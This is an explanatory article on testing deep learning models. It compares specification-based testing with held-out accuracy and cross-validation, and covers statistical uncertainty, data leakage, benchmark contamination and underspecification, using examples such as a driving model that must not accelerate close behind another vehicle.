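# Testing deep learning models against a specification, beyond held-out data and cross-validation

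## What it means to test a trained model from its specification

A deep learning model is a neural network with many layers. Engineers choose its design, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs match a large collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished model distinguishes, for example, a bicycle from a pedestrian. Developers usually judge the model by its average score on examples they kept out of training.

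An older tradition in software testing starts from a specification, which is a statement, usually partial, of what a program must or must not do. Testers read the specification, work out which situations call for different behaviour, and build tests for each. Specification-based testing of a deep learning model applies this method to the trained model. It is a form of black-box testing, meaning the tester uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights or internal activity.

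The average score may not be enough when a requirement applies to only a few inputs. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that controls a car using images from a windshield camera and must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane. If one recorded image in a thousand shows a vehicle in that position, a model could get every one of those images wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

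### Training, validation and test data

This kind of training needs labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct outputs. For the driving model, these could be camera images paired with what a competent driver did at that moment. The training procedure runs the model on some of the examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with more examples, many thousands of times.

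A low error on the training examples proves little, because a big enough network can memorise them. The textbook chapter *Fundamentals of ML*, from *Deep Learning with Python*, demonstrates this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It shuffles the labels, so that a picture of a 4 may be labelled 9 and no pattern connects the images to their labels. The training loss still goes down, but performance on digits outside the training set does not improve.

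Developers therefore split their data into three sets. The optimisation procedure uses only the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose what the procedure does not adjust, such as the number of layers or when to stop training. Each time they change the model in response to its validation score, a little information about the validation examples leaks into the design. After enough rounds, the model does well on the validation set partly because they have picked it for doing so. So they estimate the finished model's error on a third set, the held-out test set, whose labelled examples play no part in training or model selection.

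When examples are few, the score depends heavily on which ones happen to land in which set. Cross-validation reduces that dependence. In the common K-fold version, developers

1. shuffle the data and cut it into K parts of equal size, called folds;
2. train a new model on every fold except the first, and score it on the first;
3. do the same for each of the other folds, starting from an untrained model each time;
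4. average the K scores.

The cross-validation result is (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K, where sᵢ is the score on fold i of the model trained without that fold. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, part of the documentation of a widely used programming library, gives an example with measurements of 150 iris flowers. A single split with 60 flowers held out gives an accuracy of 0.96. Five folds of 30 flowers give 0.96, 1, 0.96, 0.96 and 1, which average to 0.98. One mistake in a fold of 30 lowers its accuracy by about three points, so the fold scores differ by a single misclassified flower.

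K-fold cross-validation requires training the model K times, which is quick for the iris data but a serious burden for a network that takes weeks to train. Developers who use it to choose settings still need a test set of untouched examples for the final estimate. Both cross-validation and held-out testing estimate error only for inputs that resemble the collected data.

### How testers derive cases from a specification

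Testers of ordinary software can often choose better inputs than a random sample provides. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of Carnegie Mellon lecture slides, has students test a function that returns the date after a given date. Most dates in a random sample would be ordinary ones in the middle of a month. A tester who considers the calendar's rules would pick 28 February in a leap year and the last day of a 30-day month.

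*Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the basic syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), calls what the students are doing equivalence partitioning. Testers divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should process in the same way, then test one member of each group. In theory, if one member exposes a defect, any other member would too. Boundary value analysis adds tests at the edges of the groups, where programmers are more likely to make mistakes.

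Suppose the car ran conventional software that received the distance to the vehicle ahead as a number. The rule would then split distances into those up to 10 metres and those above. In an ISTQB example that fits this case, a programmer who means "x ≤ 10" types "x = 10". Tests at 10 and 11 both give the right result, but a further test at 9 exposes the mistake.

The rule applies only when the other vehicle is within the set distance, in front and in the same lane. Testers can list the eight true/false combinations of these three conditions in a decision table, with the required action beside each. The rule forbids acceleration in one combination and requires nothing in the other seven, so a test with a vehicle at 11 metres passes whatever the car does. To check the car's behaviour on that side of the boundary, testers need a second requirement, such as that the car not brake hard on an empty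 road.

Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, but testers rarely need all of them, according to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a research summary from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two parameters trigger most software failures, and three or more trigger progressively fewer. For example, a fault might appear only when an altitude is 0 and a volume is below 2.2, and any test suite that contains every pair of values would catch it. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests contain every pair. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Advanced Level Syllabus* (2025) cites a limited study in which one or two interacting conditions caused about 97% of failures. For very strong assurance, NIST advises testing combinations of four to six. All of this evidence comes from conventional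 software, so assuming that neural networks fail in the same pattern would be a guess.

### Why the method transfers badly to learned models

The calendar defines the date function's correct output for every date. A learned model has no such complete definition. Training approximates an unknown target function that developers know only through examples. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states, "ML components are specified by their training data." Testers therefore lack an oracle, which is a means of deciding whether an output passes or fails. A computer can generate a million random medical images, but it cannot supply the correct diagnosis for each. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) notes that the allowable inputs are practically infinite, so nobody can write out the expected outputs in advance.

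The inputs also cause problems. In Mozumder and colleagues' example, each camera image is 900 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 691,200 numbers. No simple formula over those numbers is true exactly when a vehicle is in the same lane. Lane lines may be solid, dashed or double, the paint may have worn away, the road may curve, and the vehicle may be a white van in glare or a dark car at dusk. Boundary testing is affected most. When distance is a single number, the neighbour of 10 is 11. In an image, moving a vehicle back by one metre changes thousands of pixels, and changing one pixel does not move the vehicle. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of software testing in robotics, counted 47 papers on black-box testing and found none that reported on boundary value analysis. The review gives no reason, but cameras and other data-rich sensors are plausibly part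 of it.

A third difficulty undermines partitioning itself. One test per group is enough only if the program treats the whole group alike, which is a fair bet when a single branch of code handles it, but a network offers no such assurance. Ahuja and colleagues show an image classifier that correctly labels a white shark but labels the same picture a washbasin after a left-right flip. Any person would put the two pictures in one group. A tester of learned models therefore needs many members of each group, and gets a failure rate instead of the pass or fail that conventional software would give. Professional testers have reached a similar view. In announcing its *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), ISTQB lists probabilistic behaviour, the difficulty of defining oracles and the need for statistical approaches among the challenges.

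The method can still work, but the specification needs a different vocabulary. Mozumder and colleagues write their conditions in terms a driving expert would use, such as distance, direction and lane, and rely on other tools to connect those terms with images.

### From requirement to interpretation

A test of this kind begins with a requirement, which is one testable item of a specification. Each requirement has a precondition, which describes the inputs it applies to, and a postcondition, which the model's output must meet for those inputs. In the driving example, the precondition is that a vehicle is close ahead in the same lane, and the postcondition is that the model does not accelerate.

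This requirement approximates a section of Virginia's driving code that forbids following another vehicle too closely. Drivers judge "closely" by a gap of two, three or four seconds. Mozumder and colleagues chose 10 metres as a distance shorter than any of those gaps, and they forbid acceleration without demanding braking, so that every violation of the requirement also violates the law. A model can still pass the test and break the law, for example by following at 12 metres on a motorway. The choice of 10 metres also assumes a speed above 18 km/h, at which a car covers that distance in two seconds. In slower traffic the requirement is stricter than the two-second rule, and a car that pulls away behind another at a green light would fail it. A careful tester would add a minimum speed to the precondition.

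Testers then need inputs that satisfy the precondition. They can search recorded driving for suitable images, alter existing ones, or use a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data. The oracle in this case is one line of code that checks whether the acceleration output is zero or less. It can be that simple because nobody has to know the ideal acceleration for each scene. However, if the vehicle in a generated image is actually in the next lane, the image doesn't satisfy the precondition, and the check can report a failure when the model has done nothing wrong. Testers call this a false alarm.

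Four hundred images of family cars on straight roads at noon would all satisfy the precondition but leave out night, bends and lorries. Coverage measures how much of a set of conditions the tests have exercised, so someone has to define that set first.

If the model accelerates in 12 of 400 valid images, it failed on 3% of those images. Its failure rate on the road depends on the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in use, and a test suite full of rare and difficult scenes will not match that profile. ISTQB recommends drawing random tests from the operational profile to test whether a product serves its users, and ignoring usage to test whether it meets its specification. According to the first principle in the ISTQB syllabus, testing can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none, so a model that passes every test may still have defects.

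### Black-box testing, white-box testing and formal verification

Many authors call a neural network a "black box" because its workings are hard to understand. In black-box testing, the term means that the tester checks outputs without using the internals, which is possible even for a ten-line program that is easy to understand. Such testing can show that a model violates a requirement on a particular input and, with a suitable sample, estimate how often violations occur. Because the tests do not depend on the model's internals, they remain usable after developers retrain or replace it.

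White-box testing derives its tests from the program's internal structure. For ordinary code, the tester might check that the tests have executed every statement. For networks, researchers have proposed analogues such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers in this line of work. The typical tool mutates some starting inputs and uses the change in coverage to decide which inputs to mutate next and how. This approach assumes that wider coverage makes finding errors more likely, but the survey lists the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. The CMU slides note that such tools often create unrealistic inputs and that the usefulness of the measures is unclear. White-box testing can therefore show which parts of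 a network the tests have reached, but it may not show whether the network follows the driving rule.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated region. For example, it can prove that changing an image by less than a certain amount never alters the model's output. This is much stronger evidence than any number of passed tests, but it requires a mathematical description of the region, and "in the same lane" does not have one. Formal verification is also hard to apply to large models. According to the National Academies report, researchers benchmarked the leading methods on small image collections such as MNIST, and verification was "orders of magnitude behind" the perception models then in use.

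Two American reports from 2025 describe how much of this work remains to be done. The National Academies research agenda states that most machine learning research evaluates models alone, usually only for accuracy on a task. It finds little guidance in research, standards or engineering practice on evaluating a whole system in the setting where people will use it. A driving model's score alone cannot establish whether a car is safe, because safety also depends on the brakes, other sensors and perhaps a human driver. The agenda also calls for metrics tied to particular tasks and operating scenarios, because general performance figures are not enough to judge safety.

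*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop prompted by the US National Science Foundation's safety programme, criticises current testing because it requires manual labelling, lacks adequate coverage measures and sometimes has little relation to real use. It adds that statistical guarantees can miss rare events and that deployed models are hard to monitor because there are no correct answers to compare their outputs with. The report calls requirements-based testing of deep networks "largely unexplored", but that sentence follows the abstract of *RBT4DNN* almost word for word, so the two works are closer to one judgement than to two. The workshop's participants also suggested that models that handle both text and images might let testers state a requirement in words and check it on pictures, without having to define it in pixels.

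## What held-out accuracy and cross-validation estimate

A held-out test set and cross-validation each produce one error rate. The held-out rate estimates how often the particular model tested will be wrong, which is what an engineer wants to know before installing a trained network in a car. Developers often read the cross-validation rate the same way, but that reading is doubtful. A researcher comparing two network designs wants to know how well each design tends to turn out, given a certain kind and amount of data, rather than the error of one trained network.

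### One model's error and the average over many models

Suppose a training procedure turns a training set D of n examples into a model f_D. Let the loss L be 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The error of this one model is

Err(D) = expected value of L(f_D(x), y) over new examples (x, y), with D fixed.

The new examples come from the same population as the training data. The average error is

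Err = expected value of Err(D) over training sets of size n from that population.

For example, training on 50,000 images from one set of drives might produce a network that is wrong 2.1% of the time. If the camera car had taken other streets, the same procedure might have produced a network that is wrong 1.9% or 2.4% of the time. These figures are values of Err(D), and Err is the mean of Err(D) over all the sets of drives that could have happened.

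A held-out test set estimates Err(D) directly. If developers freeze the model and then draw test examples at random from the population, the chance that the model gets any one of them wrong is Err(D), so the share it gets wrong equals Err(D) on average. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces the idea to work on regression from 1931. The method works for any kind of model, but only if the model stays frozen. If developers retrain after scoring, with the test examples added to the training data, the model they release has no test score.

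Err is harder to estimate. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, show that judging a fitted model is easy with enough held-out data, but judging the procedure that produced it is fundamentally limited when data are scarce. Ten thousand test images give ten thousand observations of one model but only one observation of the procedure, because each observation of the procedure needs its own training set and training run. A procedure is stable if small changes to the training data barely change the model. Luo and Barber found that stability does not help unless the procedure is so stable that it produces practically the same model every time.

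For ordinary image classifiers, part of the gap between test error and true error appears to be small. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed between runs. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. Almost all of that spread was luck with those particular images. When Jordan split the test set in two, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. The variance in true error was about one-twentieth of the variance in test scores, which puts the standard deviation of true error near 0.03 points.

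Jordan kept the training images fixed, so the experiment does not measure how much a different set of images would have changed the network. The finding also fails when training is unstable or the test images come from a different distribution.

### Which error cross-validation follows

In K-fold cross-validation, developers score K models and then usually release another one, trained on all the data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, asked whether the resulting average says much about that final model. They proved an answer for ordinary least squares, which fits a linear formula by minimising squared errors. The proof also requires data that follow a linear formula plus normally distributed noise of constant size. It goes as follows:

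1. Add a fixed linear function of the features to every target value. Least squares absorbs the change into its coefficients, so each prediction moves by as much as its target does and every cross-validation error stays the same. For given features, the cross-validation estimate therefore depends only on the residuals, which are the gaps between the targets and the formula fitted to all the data.
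2. By a classical result, the residuals are statistically independent of the fitted coefficients once the features are known.
3. The true error of the final model depends only on its coefficients. Given the features, it is therefore independent of the cross-validation estimate.

If the noise in the data happened to produce an unusually bad model, the cross-validation estimate would be no more likely than usual to be high. Cross-validation on a second dataset with the same features and fresh noise would be just as informative about that model. The estimate is still useful because it is closer to Err, the average error over training sets, than to Err(D), the error of the model trained on D.

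The theorem does not cover deep networks. Bates and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulations of logistic regression, although there the estimate followed the final model's error a little, as it did when they added a penalty on large coefficients to a linear model. Reading cross-validation as an estimate of the average is therefore a sensible but unproven default for a deep network.

Teams that build large networks seldom use K-fold cross-validation, because they can rarely run K full trainings. Choosing settings without bias through nested cross-validation takes many more, because it runs a complete cross-validation inside each outer training set. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, it takes 505 trainings, according to the tutorial *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). The tutorial adds that the extra computation may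 bring little benefit when developers fix the whole procedure in advance and score the model once on a large, untouched test set.

### How uncertain a cross-validated score is

A score is hard to interpret without a confidence interval, which is a range calculated so that it contains the true error in a stated share of repetitions of the experiment, such as 90%. The width of the usual interval for cross-validation is based on the standard deviation of the n losses, one per example, divided by √n. This would be correct if the losses were independent.

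Cross-validation results on different examples are not independent, because every example is used for both training and testing. The same model is tested on all the examples in a fold, so if that model is poor, errors on any two of them are more likely. When two examples are in different folds, each helped to train the model tested on the other. With five folds, those two models also share three quarters of their training data.

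Let a₁ be the variance of a single loss, a₂ the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation average is

a₁ · 1/n + a₂ · (n/K − 1)/n + a₃ · (n − n/K)/n.

The usual interval uses only the first term. Since the covariances are typically positive, the interval is too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a case with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of them informative. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The variance estimate was about 2.65 times too small, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

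In 2004 Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no variance estimate from a single run of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of data. A run provides the average squared loss, the average product of two losses in the same fold, and the average product of two losses in different folds. If μ is the mean loss, these averages estimate a₁ + μ², a₂ + μ² and a₃ + μ², where a₁ is the variance of a single loss and a₂ and a₃ are the covariances within and between folds. This leaves three equations for four unknowns. The variance of the cross-validation result is a weighted sum of a₁, a₂ and a₃, with weights that add up to 1. Combining the three averages with those weights therefore estimates the variance plus μ², and the run provides no separate unbiased estimate of μ² to subtract.

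Researchers have worked around the result by training more models or by making more assumptions. Bates and colleagues hold out one fold, run cross-validation on the rest, and compare that estimate with the error on the held-out fold. Repeating this shows how far off cross-validation estimates usually are. In a simulation much like the first, their method reduced the misses from 28% to 13%. It takes a lot of computation, though, because one pass with ten folds requires 100 model fits and they averaged over 200 random splits.

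Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, instead assume that the training procedure is stable, and prove that their intervals then become exact as the dataset grows. These intervals are for the average error of the K models trained in the run, which is neither Err nor the error of the released model. Many other methods have been proposed, and *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) benchmarks 13 methods on seven learning algorithms.

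Intervals also contain the true value less often than they should on real data. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran five-fold cross-validation on 2,047 public tabular datasets, and the default 95% intervals contained the true value 55% of the time. Correlation between the scores may not explain the whole shortfall, because with only five scores the default formula would reach about 88% even if they were independent.

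### Why K-fold is still a good way to split data

The K-fold average itself need not be unusually noisy, despite the trouble with intervals. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) derives an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validation estimate. An example affects the estimate through its own test and through the models it helps to train. In K-fold, every example is tested once and used for training K − 1 times, so all examples have equal weight. To first order (ignoring terms that shrink faster than 1/n), no other scheme with the same training size has a lower variance.

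Repeated random splits give a less precise estimate than cross-validation with the same number of trainings. With ten random splits into 90% training and 10% test data, some examples appear in the test data three times and others never do. By O'Connell and Speiser's formula, this makes the part of the variance that comes from testing 1.9 times as large as in ten-fold cross-validation.

O'Connell and Speiser also show that the first-order variance of cross-validation does not depend on the number of folds when each fit depends only on its own training set. For scores that average over single examples, leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold contains one example, usually has the lowest variance. This contradicts a common belief. Baygin and colleagues warn that leave-one-out can have high variance, and many textbooks attribute this to the overlap between its training sets.

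The formula also shows that the usual variance estimate omits the effect of training on different data. In a test that scored predicted probabilities by their squared error, the omitted terms made up 45% of the first-order variance. These terms vanish in the limit when the reported score is the same smooth loss that training minimised. Developers of classifiers usually train on one loss and report accuracy, so the terms may not vanish for them. O'Connell and Speiser checked their predictions on a simple smoothing method, so their results do not indicate how large the omitted terms would be for a deep network.

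An interval for the difference between two models can be wrong even when the interval for each model is sound. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2026) compared two fits of the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to zero. The two fits used slightly different penalties. Intervals for a single fit were accurate, but intervals for the difference between the two were far too narrow.

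As the data grow, the two fits become nearly identical, so the difference between their losses shrinks. The effect of swapping one training example also shrinks, but too slowly for the standard proof that the intervals work. That proof requires nγ/σ² to approach zero, where σ² is the variance of the expected loss difference across test examples and γ measures how much a swap changes that difference. For the two Lasso fits, nγ/σ² grows at least as fast as √n, so more data don't solve the problem.

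The proof covers only the Lasso and a closely related method, on data that follow a linear formula. Still, comparing slightly different settings of one procedure is among the main uses of cross-validation. In such comparisons, a small advantage is weak evidence that one setting is better, even when the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

### What 10,000 test images reveal about a rare condition

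The uncertainty is much simpler to calculate for a frozen model tested on independent images. If the model gets a share q of m images right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(q(1 − q)/m). With 98% accuracy on 10,000 images, this is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 97.7% to 98.3%, which is precise enough for most decisions about overall accuracy.

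Suppose that 0.5% of the images show a vehicle close ahead in the same lane. The test set contains about 50 of them. If the model is right on 49, its accuracy in this condition is again 98%, but the standard error is two percentage points, about 14 times as large. If it is right on all 50, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong because 50 successes do not prove that the model never fails.

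A different calculation handles this case. If the model fails with probability p on each test and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%, since any higher failure rate would make such a clean run even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

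For n = 50, the bound is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. A model that fails in 5% of such situations has a 7.7% chance of passing all 50 tests. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the required number of tests is roughly 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passed | Random images to collect, if 0.5% show the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 12,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 60,000 |
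| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 600,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 600 million |

The last column shows the practical obstacle for held-out data. A tester who can produce images of the condition on demand needs about 3,000 of them to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, while a tester who waits for them to turn up in random driving has to collect and label 200 times as many images. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to bound the rate at 0.1% to about 4,700.

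Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, apply the formula to software that estimates a shopper's age at a self-checkout. Because missing a child who tries to buy alcohol breaks the law and stopping an adult only causes a delay, they set the age threshold just high enough to catch every under-18 in the test set, then count how many adults get through without a check. In a simulation with 600 minors, one child's badly overestimated age raised the threshold to 26.9 years, and only 71% of adults got through.

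Ivrissimtzis and colleagues call the formula a rule of thumb because real failure probabilities differ from person to person. This variation alone does no harm if testers draw the cases at random, because the bound then applies to the average failure rate. A more serious problem is that the researchers choose the threshold after seeing the test results. A threshold chosen this way is guaranteed to pass, so they warn that the reliability figure can be too optimistic.

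Independence is also easy to overestimate. Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so a model that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for the effective number of independent examples,

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of records, m the number of records per group and ρ the correlation within a group. Suppose 3,000 frames come from 60 video clips of 50 frames each, with a correlation of 0.6. The effective number is then about 99. If the model passes every frame, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would support.

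### How a test score becomes too high

All these calculations assume that the model and its developers have learned nothing from the test examples. Leakage occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use reaches the model during development. A living survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, which Roth cites, lists 648 papers in 30 fields affected by leakage.

To measure which kinds of leakage matter most, Roth ran a correct cross-validation on each dataset and a second one with a single deliberate mistake, using the same folds. The score was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Textbooks emphasise the mistake of rescaling the features using averages from all the data, including the test examples, but this changed AUC by less than 0.005. Choosing among several models by their test scores raised AUC by 0.040 on average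 and inflated it on 92% of datasets. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045.

Choosing by test score causes this inflation because each score is the model's true performance plus some luck, and the highest score tends to come from a lucky model. The effect of luck shrinks as the test set grows. In Roth's data, the gain from picking a seed vanished once a dataset had 5,000 rows, but half the datasets had fewer than about 1,900. Roth leaves open how far these figures apply to images and text.

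In Jordan's experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points between training runs. With that much variation, the best of ten runs would on average score about 0.23 points above the mean, and nearly all of that gain would be luck. The gain is small, but for most of the benchmark's history its two best methods were less than one point apart.

Repeated use of a test set has the same effect, even if no one intends it. A team that changes its network after seeing the test score has turned the test set into a validation set, and needs a new test set for the final estimate. Public leaderboards cannot easily supply a new test set, because thousands of entrants submit to the same one. One proposal, the Ladder algorithm, releases a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, which gives entrants less information to exploit.

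Splitting the data in the wrong units also inflates scores. If developers assign video frames to training and test sets at random, frames from one drive end up in both, and the network can score well by recognising the street. A test of performance on new drives has to keep all frames from a drive in the same set, just as a test on new patients has to keep both of a patient's eyes in the same set. Random folds can also let a model train on records later than the test records, which raised AUC by an average of 0.023 on 14 of Roth's datasets with genuine timestamps.

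Baygin and colleagues suggest checking for leakage by shuffling the labels and repeating the entire analysis. Performance should fall to chance, and if it stays clearly above that, information is leaking. This check won't catch every leak, so they also advise searching for duplicates and repeating the evaluation with whole patients or sites held out.

### Test items in web-scale training data

Developers train large language models on text gathered from much of the public web. Popular tests are on the web too, often with their answers, and people copy them into papers, forum posts and code repositories. A developer who has never looked at a test may therefore have trained a model on it. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation in language processing and lists this contamination among 22 recurring concerns. When a company does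 not disclose its training data, outsiders struggle to tell whether the model was trained on a test, and whether it memorized an answer or worked it out.

One detection method that Dhar and colleagues describe uses the order of the test items. The published order of a list of unrelated questions is arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the list should assign that order no higher probability than a random reordering. If the model assigns the published order a clearly higher probability, it was probably trained on the list. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can miss a test whose questions appeared in the training data separately or paraphrased.

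It is easier to show that a score is inflated than to measure by how much. Roth could run every analysis with and without the mistake, but doing the same for a large language model would require retraining it without the test items. In Roth's experiments with copied rows, all six algorithms scored too high when 10% of the data consisted of duplicates that crossed between training and test sets. The standardised effect was three times as large for decision trees, which can memorise single rows, as for naive Bayes, a simple method that mostly cannot. Large networks can memorise a great deal, as the experiment with shuffled digit labels showed, so contamination probably affects them strongly. However, Roth's experiments used small models on tables, so their results cannot be used to correct a language model's score.

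### What held-out data does well

A clean held-out test remains the best way to measure how often a frozen model is wrong on inputs like those its developers collected. Developers can run it without written requirements or a theory of how the model works. The standard error is simple to calculate, and the labels can be reused for later models if developers watch for the selection effects described above.

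Held-out data is particularly good for comparing two frozen models, because both can be tested on the same examples. Suppose one network scores 98.0% on 10,000 images and another scores 98.3%. If the scores came from separate test sets of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.19 percentage points, and a gap of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. On a shared test set, only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the second network alone is right on 80 images and the first alone on 50, the gap is 30 images with a standard error of about 11, and a gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

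Random test data can also expose failures that no one anticipated. A tester working from a list of requirements will look for vehicles close ahead, pedestrians at night and worn lane markings. A random sample of real driving may include a horse trailer, a mirrored lorry or a road covered in leaves, and the model's mistakes on these lower its score even if no requirement covers them. However, the sample represents only the places and times where the developers collected it, so the score can be misleading when conditions change.

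## Why models with equal test scores can behave differently

Suppose that in every recorded drive, each vehicle close ahead had its brake lights on. One network might learn to judge the distance to the vehicle, and another might learn to look for a pair of red lights. Both would be right on the same held-out images, because the two cues never conflict in the recordings. If a lorry with broken brake lights stopped ahead, the network that relies on the lights might accelerate.

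A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. This becomes a problem when the models differ on inputs that the data does not settle, such as the lorry. Developers may then get a good or a bad model depending on something as arbitrary as the random seed that sets the starting weights.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known account of the problem. Its simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 per day with D = 5 gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with D = 10. Both pairs fit early case counts equally well, but the epidemics they imply later diverge. In the paper's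 simulation, two equally good fits to the early data predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The predicted peak depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

### Retraining with a new random seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks by training copies of a model on the same data, changing only the random seed or a similarly small detail. They confirmed that the copies scored nearly the same on held-out data, then compared the copies on inputs chosen to test particular behaviour.

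For images, they used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation between copies in percentage points. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar kinds of objects in varied positions and settings.

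| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

On pixelated images, a ResNet-50 copy two standard deviations above the mean would get about 25% right, and a copy two below would get about 15%. Developers could barely tell the two apart from their ordinary ImageNet scores.

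The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet. Every ResNet-50 lost roughly 50 points, so most of the drop is common to all of them and underspecification explains little of it. But models with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes. On average, two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

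The language experiments used BERT, a model that developers pretrain on general text and then fine-tune for a task. Five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tunings each gave 100 models. All of them scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. That score barely predicted which models would do well when words shared by the two sentences no longer signalled the right answer (rank correlation 0.07). It was a somewhat better predictor of how well they handled spelling errors, with correlations of about 0.4.

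The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten copies of a retina classifier varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera type probably does not explain the difference. D'Amour and colleagues tested a skin-condition classifier on four skin types and found variation beyond chance in only one (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence.

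They also studied 15 networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The time of a blood test depends partly on ward routine, so they shifted the recorded times and removed tests unrelated to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts across the networks. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the timestamps did equally well on held-out data, so the networks did not need to rely on them.

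Later work by Jordan supports the main finding. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks from different training runs had almost identical true error on images from the training distribution, but the runs differed when the test distribution changed.

Training with different seeds may also miss many possible models. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched for such models by training several networks together and penalising any two that responded to the same small changes in an input. A second penalty kept the networks sensitive to changes that occur in natural images, so that they would not differ only in how they responded to meaningless pixel noise. Three networks trained to answer questions about photographs gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude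 that held-out performance cannot identify the best model for shifted data without further assumptions from developers.

Underspecification also makes it harder to show that one model is better than another. If two copies of a network trained with different random seeds can differ significantly on new data, a similar gap between two designs may be due to chance. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to a statistical test for medical imaging models, and finds that researchers need stronger evidence to claim an improvement when it is included.

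### Shortcuts and the pneumonia X-rays

A shortcut is a feature, such as the brake lights, that predicts the right answer in the collected data but is not what the task is about, so it may fail elsewhere. Sometimes a model can score just as well without the shortcut, and whether it learns the shortcut depends on chance. In other cases the shortcut improves the held-out score, so training favours it whatever the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have been based on information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignored the marks would do worse on the held-out images.

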